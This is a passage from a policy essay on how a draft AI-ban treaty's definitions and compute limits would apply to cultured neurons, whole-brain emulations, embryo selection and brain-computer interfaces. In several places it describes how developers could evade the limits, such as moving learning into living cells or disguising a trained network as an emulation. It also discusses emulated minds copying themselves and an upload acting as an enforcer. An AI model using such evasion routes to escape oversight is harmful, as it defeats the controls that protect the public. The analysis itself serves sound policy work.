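The electronics are easier to assess, and they may decide the matter. In the Doom project, conventional software learned which pulses to send. Its developer Sean Cole, writing as SeanCole02, in *doom-neuron*, argues that the cells learned too, because learning stopped when random signals or silence replaced their spikes, and play still improved after the encoding software had stopped changing. The same kind of culture can therefore fall on either side of the definition, depending on the software beside it:

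| Experiment | Do the cells learn? | Does the software learn? | Training run under the draft agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braille (New Atlas) | No | Yes | Yes, a very small one |
| Doom (SeanCole02) | Probably | Yes | Yes, at least for the software |
| Finding food, within one trial (Zhou and colleagues) | Yes | No | Only if synapses count as parameters |

An inspector who measured only the software would record the least training in the experiment where the cells did the most learning. A developer could exploit this to stay under the limits by moving as much of the learning as possible from the software into the cells.

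### A culture that escapes and research that doesn't

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A CL1 holds 800,000, so holding that many would take about 107,500 units, which would cost $3.8 billion at list price. Nobody knows how to organise so many cultured cells into anything that thinks, so the result would not be a brain. But if somebody worked out how, the cells would add nothing to the count of H100-equivalents, and inspectors looking for AI chips could miss them. The inspectors would have to look for incubators and nutrient fluid, which hospitals and drug companies also buy.

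The drafters could close this gap by extending the definition to any system that learns, "whether living or not", but that would also cover medical research. *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?* describes proposals to use organoids to study viruses, environmental toxins, genetic disorders of the nervous system and cancer. David Haussler, who worked on the pole-balancing study, says its goal is to advance brain research and the treatment of disease, not to replace computers.

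Exempting organoids that nobody trains would protect only part of this research. Kagan says neurons playing a game respond to drugs and show disease differently from neurons that receive no information. If so, the feedback loop that makes a culture look like an AI also makes it useful for testing medicines. An exemption based on purpose would be no better, because anyone could claim a medical purpose.

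A cap on the number of connected neurons would probably work best, because even HIVE's 15 linked CL1s hold only a tiny fraction of the number in a human brain. At 800,000 neurons per unit, they hold about 12 million. The cap would be a guess, like the limit of 16 H100s, and it would need revising as people learned to do more with fewer cells. Counting neurons is also harder than it sounds. RTVI's *«Подлинный сдвиг»*, which covers a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore, notes that some news reports give 800,000 neurons per unit and others at least 200,000.

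### Seizing something that might suffer

An enforcer can destroy forbidden chips without much concern for their welfare, but living neurons might be different. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue that, on the DishBrain team's own assumptions, the system's design may risk creating artificial suffering. According to the free energy principle, neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, and DishBrain gives them such input after every miss.

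A culture can avoid something without feeling bad about it. Kagan compares asking whether the cells like playing Doom to asking whether a computer likes its reward function. The risk of suffering seems small for a single layer of cells that forgets the game between sessions. It would presumably grow if cultures had more cells, more complex structures and longer memories, which are also the changes most likely to make them dangerous. As the enforcer's reasons to destroy a culture grew stronger, destroying it would also become harder to justify.

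The enforcer couldn't easily postpone the decision either. A seized GPU can sit in a warehouse for years while a court hears the case, but technicians in Singapore have to feed the neurons every three days, and even then the cells live for only about six months. The culture would die if the enforcer did nothing, but feeding it would mean maintaining the thing the enforcer was supposed to prevent. Disconnecting the electrodes would stop the culture from acting on the world but also cut it off from all input, and nobody knows whether it would feel relief, torment or nothing at all.

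## Whole-brain emulation: a mind copied rather than trained

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces how a particular brain works closely enough to behave as that brain would. Its makers would scan the brain, work out how its neurons connect, and run a model of them on ordinary computers. The emulation would be a file, so an enforcer who seized it could store it without supplying the nutrients that a dish of neurons needs. Nobody has yet made a faithful emulation of any animal, but several groups have made partial ones of worms and fruit flies.

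Emulations matter to a ban on AI because their makers would try to measure the weights in a brain rather than find them by training. Training an ordinary AI takes a lot of computation, which inspectors can count. For an emulation, evolution and a lifetime of experience would already have done the equivalent of that training in a living brain, and no treaty limits that process.

### Copying a brain and imitating its owner

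*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

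People already make such imitations. *Sideloading* describes how to make a language model imitate a particular person by giving it a very long prompt about them. The first subject was Alexey Turchin, who proposed the AI Police.

The line between the two is partly a matter of choice, because an emulation has to reproduce the brain's causal processes only "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". A companion page, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum. The model must include nearly all the brain's neurons and several types of cell, follow an accurate map of the synapses, and have fine enough time resolution to represent spikes. Each neuron must at least add up its inputs and fire. The minimum does not include learning, so a model that could not form new memories might still qualify.

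### Recording, mapping and running

Making an emulation takes three abilities. The first is recording the activity of a living brain, which shows how its neurons respond. No one has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Most large recordings use molecules that glow when a neuron is active, and take 1 to 30 pictures a second, usually too few to detect single spikes. In mice, researchers can follow about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain. In people, they can record only tiny regions, and only during medical treatment.

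The second ability is mapping the connections, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects.

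Fruit flies are the largest animals with finished wiring maps. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male fly, about 166,700 neurons. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of our spinal cord, so modellers can use it to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports on another map, which *Nature* published in June, that traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body.

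The third ability is running the model. One graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. Supercomputers have run networks roughly the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and no human connectome to copy.

| Animal | Neurons | Size in fly brains | Wiring mapped so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 300 | 0.002 | All, in about ten individuals |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.7 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way |
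| Fruit fly | 140,000 (brain only) | 1 | All |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 614,000 | A cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain |

The human sample contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104. At $100 a neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. The images of a human brain would fill at least a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Prices will presumably keep falling, but it is hard to believe the plan will succeed. The larger mouse projects now under way aim to map 2 to 3% of the brain.

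### What a wiring map leaves out

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly brain in 2024 that takes almost everything from the connectome. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains how it works. If Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign when neuron j inhibits its target, then the strength of the connection is

wᵢⱼ = c × Aᵢⱼ

where c is a single constant for the whole brain. A neuron with 20 synapses onto another therefore pushes it twice as hard as a neuron with 10. All the neurons have the same threshold, the same delay and so on. This is a drastic simplification, yet when the modellers activated the neurons that sense sugar, the signal spread to those that make a fly eat.

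The fly is a favourable case because its wiring varies little between individuals and largely determines what its circuits do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does depends on learning. A connectome also gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, not their exact strengths and delays or the electrical properties of each cell. Most connectomes contain little about the chemicals that change a brain's state, so a fly modelled this way lacks states such as hunger, sleepiness and readiness to mate. Activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal would help fill these gaps, but researchers rarely have both. They have had a connectome of *C. elegans* since 1986 and still cannot emulate the worm faithfully.

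Learning is probably the hardest part to add. Imaging every synapse in a brain destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same brain twice to see how experience changed it. The way synapses change also depends on delicate chemistry. Some sedatives stop people from forming memories, and a night without sleep makes memories harder to keep. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person at first and then drift, much as people change when they take a drug for years.

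### Eon's fly and the digital sphinx

In March 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the work more modestly, as a combination of published parts. Shiu, now the company's head of engineering and a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, supplied the brain model. Other laboratories supplied a model of the visual system and the body, which has 87 joints.

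Every 15 milliseconds, the software passes signals between brain and body. If a leg touches sugar, the software activates taste neurons in the brain model. It then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain, such as one type that controls forward speed and two that control steering. A real fly has more than a thousand of these. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate a walking fly, turn the commands into leg movements. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body, and the visual signals hardly influence what the fly does. Eon compares its method to predicting where a car will go from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

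Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team answered with the "digital sphinx", which *eLife* published in August. They connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. Signals from the body enter the worm's connectome, and an ordinary artificial neural network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that work, to train that network until the fly walked.

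A worm has no legs, so its connectome can't contain a plan for walking on six. The trained network must have supplied it. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes two outside neuroscientists on what this implies for Eon's work. Srinivas Turaga thought that a random network connected to the body in the same way might produce a walking fly, and Benjamin Cowley recommended trying one as a control. Shiu conceded that Eon's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Transmitter reports that Eon used reinforcement learning, while Eon mentions only imitation, but in either case training produced the steps.

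The same confusion spread in September, when hobbyists used Janelia's map to make virtual flies play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a brain turning sensation into action. The developer of the Beat Saber fly had trained it on one song, and it could not play others. Several other demonstrations added so much training to the connectome that the connectome was "beside the point".

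Real wiring can still make a difference. One group of engineers built a controller with the fly brain's own connections and trained it to make a virtual fly walk, turn and fly. They then made the comparison Cowley asked for, testing it against versions whose connections they had shuffled or drawn at random, and found that the real connections helped.

### Four systems under the test definitions

An enforcer whose definition has to last for decades would have to decide whether it covers both kinds of fly, the sphinx, and perhaps one day an emulated person whose owners copy her and run her at high speed.

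| System | AI under the draft agreement? | AI system under the EU Act? | Covered by a ban on whatever could cause extinction? | Did its makers carry out a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly model with weights read from the connectome | Probably | Doubtful | No | Hardly: they fitted one constant |
| Fly model with parameters trained on tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, a small one |
| Digital sphinx | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for the network that moves the legs |
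| Human emulation, run fast and copied | Yes | Very probably | Depends on speed, copies and character | Not for anything they measured |

The draft agreement defines AI as a kind of computational system and makes no exception for systems copied from nature. An exact copy of a person's mind on a computer would plainly be a computational system in the drafters' sense, though the living person presumably would not.

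The EU's wording fits emulations less well. An AI system must infer its outputs and be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", as SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* quotes the Act. Nobody designed a fly to be autonomous, and it is a stretch to call what Shiu's model does inference. An emulated person would make decisions and recommendations, so a court could more easily find that she meets the definition. The hardware should not matter, since the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) accept even quantum computers as machine-based.

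The last column matters most, because the draft's numerical limits on training apply only to processes that optimise an AI's parameters. Suppose one laboratory measures the strength of a synapse as 0.7, and another arrives at 0.7 by training a model to walk. If all their other numbers also match, the two models will behave identically, but only the second laboratory has carried out a training run. The limits therefore depend on how the parameters were obtained, which was a reasonable proxy for danger while computation was the only known way to get a capable set.

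A human emulation would mix the two kinds. Since nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry relate to its behaviour, then using that knowledge to fill in the values for larger brains. Whoever trained the model that predicts those values would have to count its training. The emulation would receive trillions of parameters from that model with no further optimisation, so a very large mind could depend on a very small training run.

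The limits could also prohibit an emulation because it can learn. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁹ operations a second. If the emulation's everyday learning counts as training, and an inspector counts all its computation as they would for an ordinary AI, it would reach the monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP after about 17 minutes and the prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 28 hours. An emulation of a person who could form no new memories would add nothing to the count, however long it ran.

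Exempting emulations from the training limits to solve this would be risky. A developer could build a larger version of the sphinx by placing a scanned worm brain in the middle of a huge trained network, then call the whole thing an emulation and train the rest without limit. An inspector could not expose the trick just by scrambling the worm's connections. The legs would stop working, but only because the network was trained to read that particular brain's signals. To find out whether the worm's wiring contributes anything, the inspector would have to put in a random brain and train the network again. That takes little compute for a virtual fly, but for a dangerous AI it would mean repeating the training run that the treaty exists to prevent. The draft avoids the problem because it has no such exemption and counts the sphinx's trained part like any other network.

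### Microscopes, memory and research

The draft's chip limit would cover emulations better than its training limits would. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Emulations need a lot of memory because every synapse takes up space whether or not it is active. A mouse emulation would need 1,000 to 2,000 gigabytes, so it could fall on either side of the limit. Estimates of the speed it would need vary widely, from about 0.1 to 10 H100-equivalents, but all are below the limit.

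A human emulation would need one to three million gigabytes, roughly 800 to 2,300 times the limit. Running it at normal speed would take about 10,000 H100-equivalents of computation. Only a monitored data centre could lawfully house it, but the inspectors there would be checking that nobody was training a large AI. An emulation that did not learn would look to them like permitted use of an existing model.

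Enforcers could also watch for brain scanning. At present speeds, twenty electron microscopes would take about four years to photograph a mouse brain, and a human brain has roughly 2,400 times the volume. A project with thousands of microscopes and a zettabyte of storage would be hard to hide. This sign will become less reliable as methods improve, as will the size of a training run. It would also reveal only the first copy. A finished emulation needs about a millionth of the storage of the raw images, and anyone who stole the file could skip the scanning.

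Scher and colleagues foresaw part of this and left room to restrict connectomics later. The head of the technical staff could do so at once, with the same thirty-day emergency power that covers the chip limit. But researchers could describe much of connectomics as medical research, which would stay legal. Waiting is also riskier than it is with chips, which inspectors can find and switch off. Nobody can recall a published brain map such as the fly's, which hobbyists have already put in Minecraft.

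### Would a copied mind be safer?

Some people hope that emulations could be a safer route to advanced AI, because a copied person would already have human values and programmers would not have to write them down. Zanichelli and colleagues mention this hope among the reasons people give for the research, though they do not discuss the ethics of emulation.

The hope depends on the character of the person and the quality of the copy. Plenty of decent people might not stay decent if they could think a hundred times as fast as everyone else, edit their own minds and make copies of themselves. Nobody knows, because no one has ever been in that position. The copy could also be flawed. Learning rules are the least understood part of the brain, and an error in them could slowly change someone's values. Engineers who lacked the right measurements would also be tempted to train the missing parts until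 the emulation performed well. It is much easier to reward a machine for being useful than for being like a particular person, so each gap they filled this way would make the result more like an ordinary AI. Supporters can answer that researchers would test their methods on flies and mice first. Those tests would catch many errors, but they couldn't show whether a person's honesty survives copying.

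Critics go further and argue that emulation research does harm unless it succeeds completely. They say researchers will understand parts of the brain, perhaps including how it learns so much from so few examples, long before anyone can copy a whole person. AI companies could use that knowledge to build more powerful AI years before there were any emulated people who might help to control it. One reply is that connectomics mostly maps the brain's wiring, which may reveal little about how learning works. Another is that neuroscience now contributes very little to AI. One rough estimate is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

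A different group of sceptics thinks that emulations will arrive too late. Fewer than 500 people work directly on the goal, while AI has far more money and is moving much faster. Even with a superintelligent AI to help, technicians would have to slice, stain and photograph tissue, and test the method on animals. The sceptics expect this to take at least several months and more probably over a year. The first emulations would also be expensive. If running one takes between 12,500 and 37,500 H100s, as the memory estimates imply, 100,000 chips, enough to train a frontier model, could run between two and eight emulations.

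This case is strong as things stand, but it assumes that ordinary AI keeps advancing, which a successful enforcer would prevent. If the enforcer held back conventional AI for a century, emulation would have time to arrive, and the knowledge that seems superfluous today would become the best remaining way around the ban. The critics' worry about partial emulations would then carry more weight, while their opponents' estimate of one day would describe a race that the enforcer had stopped. People drafting a definition in the 2020s have good reason to treat emulation as a distant concern, so they may leave it in a footnote that the enforcer has to apply long after their deaths.

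### Enforcing a ban on a person

Suppose a woman donates her brain to such a project when she dies. The emulation remembers her childhood, recognises her children and asks the inspectors not to delete her. Under the draft agreement, she is an AI. If she has also learned for more than 28 hours without authorisation, the agreement presumes that somebody was trying to build superintelligence.

If what matters about a person is the pattern of activity in her brain, and a copy preserves that pattern, then deleting the copy is killing a person. Some philosophers would reply that only living tissue can be conscious, which would make the copy an elaborate recording. No experiment can currently settle this. Wrongly deleting a person would be a far worse mistake than wasting storage on a recording, because it would be murder and the enforcer might repeat it thousands of times.

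The enforcer could pause her. Living neurons die within months, but a saved emulation can wait for centuries and would notice no gap when it resumed. That makes seizure much less harsh, but it would still harm her. Her children would grow old and die while she was paused, and she would lose her life with them despite having done nothing wrong. A thousand copies of her would be identical when they started, so deleting all but one at that moment might harm nobody. After a year of separate experiences, they would be a thousand people with different memories, each with something to lose.

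People will probably start objecting long before anyone can emulate a human. When the virtual flies appeared, some people online felt uneasy, and one suggested that the makers were torturing the flies. Mineault is surely right that these models are not uploaded flies and do not suffer. But an enforcer would have to draw a line between a fly model with a single fitted constant and an emulated woman who pleads for her life, and none of the three test definitions would help it decide where.

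A narrower ban would avoid most of the conflict. One emulated person running at normal speed is not obviously more dangerous than any other person, so forbidding her existence does little for the treaty's purpose. The danger comes from running her very fast, copying her many times or letting her redesign her own mind, and a rule could forbid only those things. Inspectors could roughly enforce the first two restrictions by limiting computation, since ten copies at normal speed take about as much as one copy at ten times normal speed. They would have to lower the limit as programmers found ways to run an emulation with less computation, and they would need another way to tell whether she had edited her own mind.

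### An upload as the enforcer

In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin suggests giving the enforcer's job to an emulated person. He expects this to be less risky than Goertzel's Nanny because a mind copied from a human would be more like us. The emulation would act as a kind of operating system for most of the world's computers and watch for anyone planning something dangerous.

Emulation is attractive for an enforcer with an ageing definition because a human mind does not need a formula to tell whether a strange new thing is what a rule was meant to prevent. If an emulated judge were shown a computer made of living neurons, she could ask what the drafters were afraid of, reach a verdict that other people would at least understand, and explain it to them. She would still face Hart's indeterminacy of aim, since her guess about what the drafters would have decided is only one person's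 guess.

The length of the job would cause problems whether or not she could learn. Without the ability to learn, she would keep the values and concepts she had on the day of her scan, including her idea of a computer. If she could learn, she could form new concepts, but this would rely on the least understood part of the emulation, which would have to work for longer than any human mind has lived. Her keepers could try to combine the advantages by restarting her from the original scan every year and giving her a summary of what had happened since. She would then judge each new machine with an unchanged character. But by the second century the summary would have to explain a world she barely recognised, and whoever wrote it would largely decide what she knew about that world.

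The definition would also have to exempt the emulated enforcer herself. She would be the most powerful emulation on Earth, and her job would be to stop others from making emulations like her. A rival who wanted to make one would first try to use whichever clause permitted her.

Turchin admits that uploading is behind schedule and considers neuromorphic AI intrinsically dangerous, so he proposes two substitutes in the abstract, a group of people with narrow AI or a "functional model of the human mind". A functional model built from a person's writings and habits would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, like the model trained on a diary. It might answer every question about AI that its subject had ever discussed just as the subject would have. If asked about something the subject had never imagined, it would probably produce a plausible answer of its own, and those are the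 cases for which the enforcer would need a human mind.

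## Enhanced people and brain-computer interfaces

An emulated person would count as AI under the draft agreement because she runs on a computer. Living people presumably would not, however intelligent. But some companies want to make people more intelligent by choosing their genes, and others are connecting brains to computers. If either project succeeded enough, an enforcer might encounter a person who could do what the agreement's drafters feared a machine would do.

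### The best of ten embryos

Drugs offer the smallest gains in intelligence. Caffeine and modafinil, a drug for narcolepsy, keep healthy people alert and slightly improve some test scores, but no known drug makes an ordinary person much more intelligent. Iodised salt has probably raised intelligence more than any of these drugs, because a severe lack of iodine early in life can lower a child's IQ by more than ten points. A ban on raising intelligence by chemical means would need an exemption for iodised salt.

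Embryo selection could do more. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and place one or more of the embryos in the womb. Before the transfer, technicians can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as IQ. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

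*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates how much selecting embryos could raise children's IQ. Carl Shulman co-wrote the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI (MIRI, *New Paper*, 2013), long before the institute published its draft agreement.

The estimate starts from the genetic differences between siblings. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's genes, so siblings' genetic potential varies around their parents' average in a bell curve. Shulman and Bostrom gave this curve a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 7.5 IQ points, compared with 15 for the whole population. If parents could rank ten embryos perfectly, the best would be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, a gain of about 11.5 points over choosing at random. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016)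 describes the simulation of ten million couples behind this figure.

Each extra embryo helps less than the one before. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* explains that after ten embryos, the next has about a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far. After a thousand, the chance is one in a thousand, and any improvement will probably be tiny.

### What measured predictors support

Real scores cannot rank embryos perfectly. The average gain from choosing among *n* embryos is

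gain = s × e(n), where s = 15 × r ÷ √2

Here e(n) is the average distance of the best of *n* draws above the mean, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the score and IQ. The √2 appears because the genetic variance among siblings is half that in the population. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points correspond to a score that explains half of the variance in IQ (r² = 0.5).

In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) tested a genetic score that explained only 4.3% of the differences in IQ among a group of young Greek men. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people, and found that picking the highest-scoring embryo gained about 2.5 IQ points on average with five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, and about 3 with ten.

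Companies now claim larger gains. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported in 2025 that the start-up Herasight was offering a predictor worth six to nine extra points. In September 2026 its competitor Nucleus Genomics advertised 14 points, but that is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. The company's white paper puts the gain over an average embryo at about seven points, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* warns that researchers have tested most such scores on unrelated people. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which is the right comparison, and says the score explains about 19% of the differences between them.

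| Embryos | e(n) | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption (50%) | Score of 2019 (4.3%) | Nucleus's claim (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 2.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 7.1 | 15.0 |

The percentages are the share of IQ differences that each score explains, and the gains follow from the formula. (Karavani and colleagues say that a thousand embryos would yield only 1.7 times as much as ten. That figure comes from an approximation, and the exact averages give 2.1.)

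Nucleus's arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about the 19%. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the ceiling for any score of this kind at 14%, which would give six points from ten embryos. Part of the difference is probably because Nucleus measured IQ with a short reasoning test and raised its figure to allow for the test's unreliability. An advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the most intelligent, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the average gain is real, since a weak score can raise the average while often picking the wrong embryo. Karavani and colleagues found that in families with many grown children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest only a quarter of the time.

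The gain is even smaller in practice because the best embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses in two groups of patients and found that selecting with a 2016 score would add only 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other, compared with three in theory.

### Many generations in a few years

Shulman and Bostrom's largest estimates of IQ gains come from iterated embryo selection. Technicians would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. If each cycle took six months, ten generations would take five years. With one embryo in ten selected each time, the paper's upper limits for the gain are 65 IQ points after five generations and 130 after ten.

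An IQ of 230 hardly means anything, because the scale ranks people against one another and nobody who has ever lived could serve as a reference point for that score. The procedure also hasn't been carried out in people. The main obstacle, according to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, is making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. At least one company is working on a related step. City News Service's *Super babies?* reports that Conception, which Sam Altman of OpenAI backs, is trying to turn blood cells into human eggs.

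Gene editing would change an embryo's variants directly. *How to Make Superbabies* compares embryo selection to flipping coins and hoping that most land on heads. An editor could turn the coins over one at a time. But each common variant changes IQ by a fraction of a point, scientists often don't know which of several neighbouring variants causes the effect, and every cut risks damaging the cell. Current methods can safely make only a few edits, so they would raise IQ very little.

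### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface records signals from a brain, and software decodes them into commands. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on threads about a tenth as thick as a hair. Infostart's *Csodát tett Elon Musk agychipje a lebénult sportolónál* (2026) describes a nearly five-hour operation in which a robot placed them about four millimetres deep in the part of a paralysed man's brain that controls his hand.

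To move a cursor, the software counts the spikes near each electrode many times a second. During calibration, the user tries to follow a moving target, and a learning program finds which patterns of counts go with which movements. Speech is harder to decode. A neural network estimates which speech sound the person is trying to make at each moment, and a language model then chooses the most likely words.

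Stimulation sends signals the other way. A small current through an electrode makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants use this to give deaf people a form of hearing, and stimulation of the visual cortex can make people see flashes of light. Nobody has used stimulation to put a sentence or an idea into someone's mind.

The best speech results come from universities. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded a woman's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of words wrong. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with motor neurone disease conversed at about 32 words a minute, with 2.5% of words wrong. He later reached about 56 words a minute in everyday use. People normally speak at about 160 words a minute. Each of these studies had a single participant.

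Neuralink's strongest results involve cursors and typing. The company measures performance in bits per second. Picking one key out of 32 conveys five bits, so two correct picks a second convey ten. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports that several participants have matched the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people average with a mouse. It also reports that others typed up to 40 words a minute by linking ten letters to ten imagined finger movements, but it gives no error rate for their typing.

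### The companies

Neuralink had 21 participants at the end of January 2026, with trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. No regulator has approved its brain implant for general use. Reuters' *Musk* (2025) reported that the company planned to begin high-volume production and automate the surgery in 2026, but at the end of October no newer participant count had been published.

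That month Neuralink's engineers spent three days at the home of a man who had lost his speech. They connected his implant to his phone, and he called his wife. In a separate article, Tesla Mag reports that when he thinks "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, an AI agent built on the chatbot Grok carries it out on his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these are prototypes tested with one person, and that the company has published no detailed figures for speed or accuracy.

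Surgeons can implant Synchron's device without opening the skull. They pass a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck and leave it in a blood vessel beside the brain. The operation is easier, but the device picks up much less detail because it has fewer electrodes and they sit farther from the neurons, so users mostly make simple selections. Ten people received the device in its early trials. GoEarlyBirdLab's *Ghost in the Shell to Neuralink* (2026) lists Synchron among the companies working with paralysed patients this year.

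Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has the most ambitious aim but has achieved the least so far. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that the company raised $252 million, partly from OpenAI, to combine biological and artificial intelligence. It plans to use ultrasound instead of electrodes and reach more neurons with less surgery. In 2017 Altman wrote that some kind of merger with machines was probably humanity's best-case scenario.

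### Would a faster connection help?

All these results involve restoring a lost ability. It is less clear what an implant could add for a healthy person. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimate that people produce only about 10 bits of information a second whether they type, talk or play video games, though their senses take in about a billion. If thinking itself is that slow, even a perfect interface could not transmit a person's thoughts any faster.

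Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, argues instead that people think much faster than their thumbs can type. Zheng and Meister measured behaviour, and much thought may never show up in behaviour. An interface might pick up an intention before the person has put it into words, or carry several streams of information at once. But nobody has yet shown a healthy person doing mental work faster with an implant, and the cursor results reach the ordinary human rate but don't go far beyond it.

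When someone connects an implant to an AI agent, nearly all the added power comes from the agent, which anyone with a keyboard can use too. Suppose someone gives an agent a 20-word instruction and it works for an hour. Typing the instruction at 40 words a minute takes 30 seconds, and speaking it takes about eight. Even an instant connection would shorten the whole job by less than 1%.

### A notebook as part of a mind

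In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto and Inga both believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they retrieved the address, although Otto's belief was stored in his notebook. They argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head should also count when part of it happens on paper. They add the conditions that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds there without checking, and endorsed each entry when he wrote it.

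Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can be closely connected to thinking without doing any of it. They joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that the marks in Otto's notebook mean something only because people agree on their meaning, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Robert Rupert objects that human memory has peculiarities that notebooks lack, such as old associations interfering with new ones. He argues that a science that treated memory and notebooks as one kind of thing would explain less.

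If Clark and Chalmers are right, an enforcer that seized a person's most trusted device might be removing part of a mind. A developer could exploit this view by claiming that a data centre was part of his mind. If their critics are right, the enforcer can treat the device as a tool. Neither view makes the skull the boundary of the mind. Adams and Aizawa allow that something outside the brain could think if it worked in the right way, and an implant could be a mere tool, like a pencil.

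### From notebook to implant

Suppose Lena designs viruses that deliver gene therapy. Somebody with her skills might also be able to design a pandemic, so a ban on dangerous capabilities has a reason to take an interest in her. She has four ways to extend her thinking:

| What Lena uses | AI under the draft agreement? | AI system under the EU Act? | Covered by a ban on whatever could cause extinction? | What would an enforcer regulate? |
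|---|---|---|---|---|
| A notebook | No | No | Only if Lena herself is dangerous enough | Nothing, or Lena |
| A chatbot | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the two can do together | The chatbot and its developer |
| An implant with a trained decoder | Probably, the decoder | Probably, the decoder | As with the notebook | The decoder |
| An implant that proposes her next thought | Yes, the proposing software | Yes, the proposing software | Depends on what the two can do together | The software, the connection or Lena |

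Under the draft agreement, the chatbot's developer would have had to respect the training limits, but Lena could use the chatbot freely because the draft permits inference.

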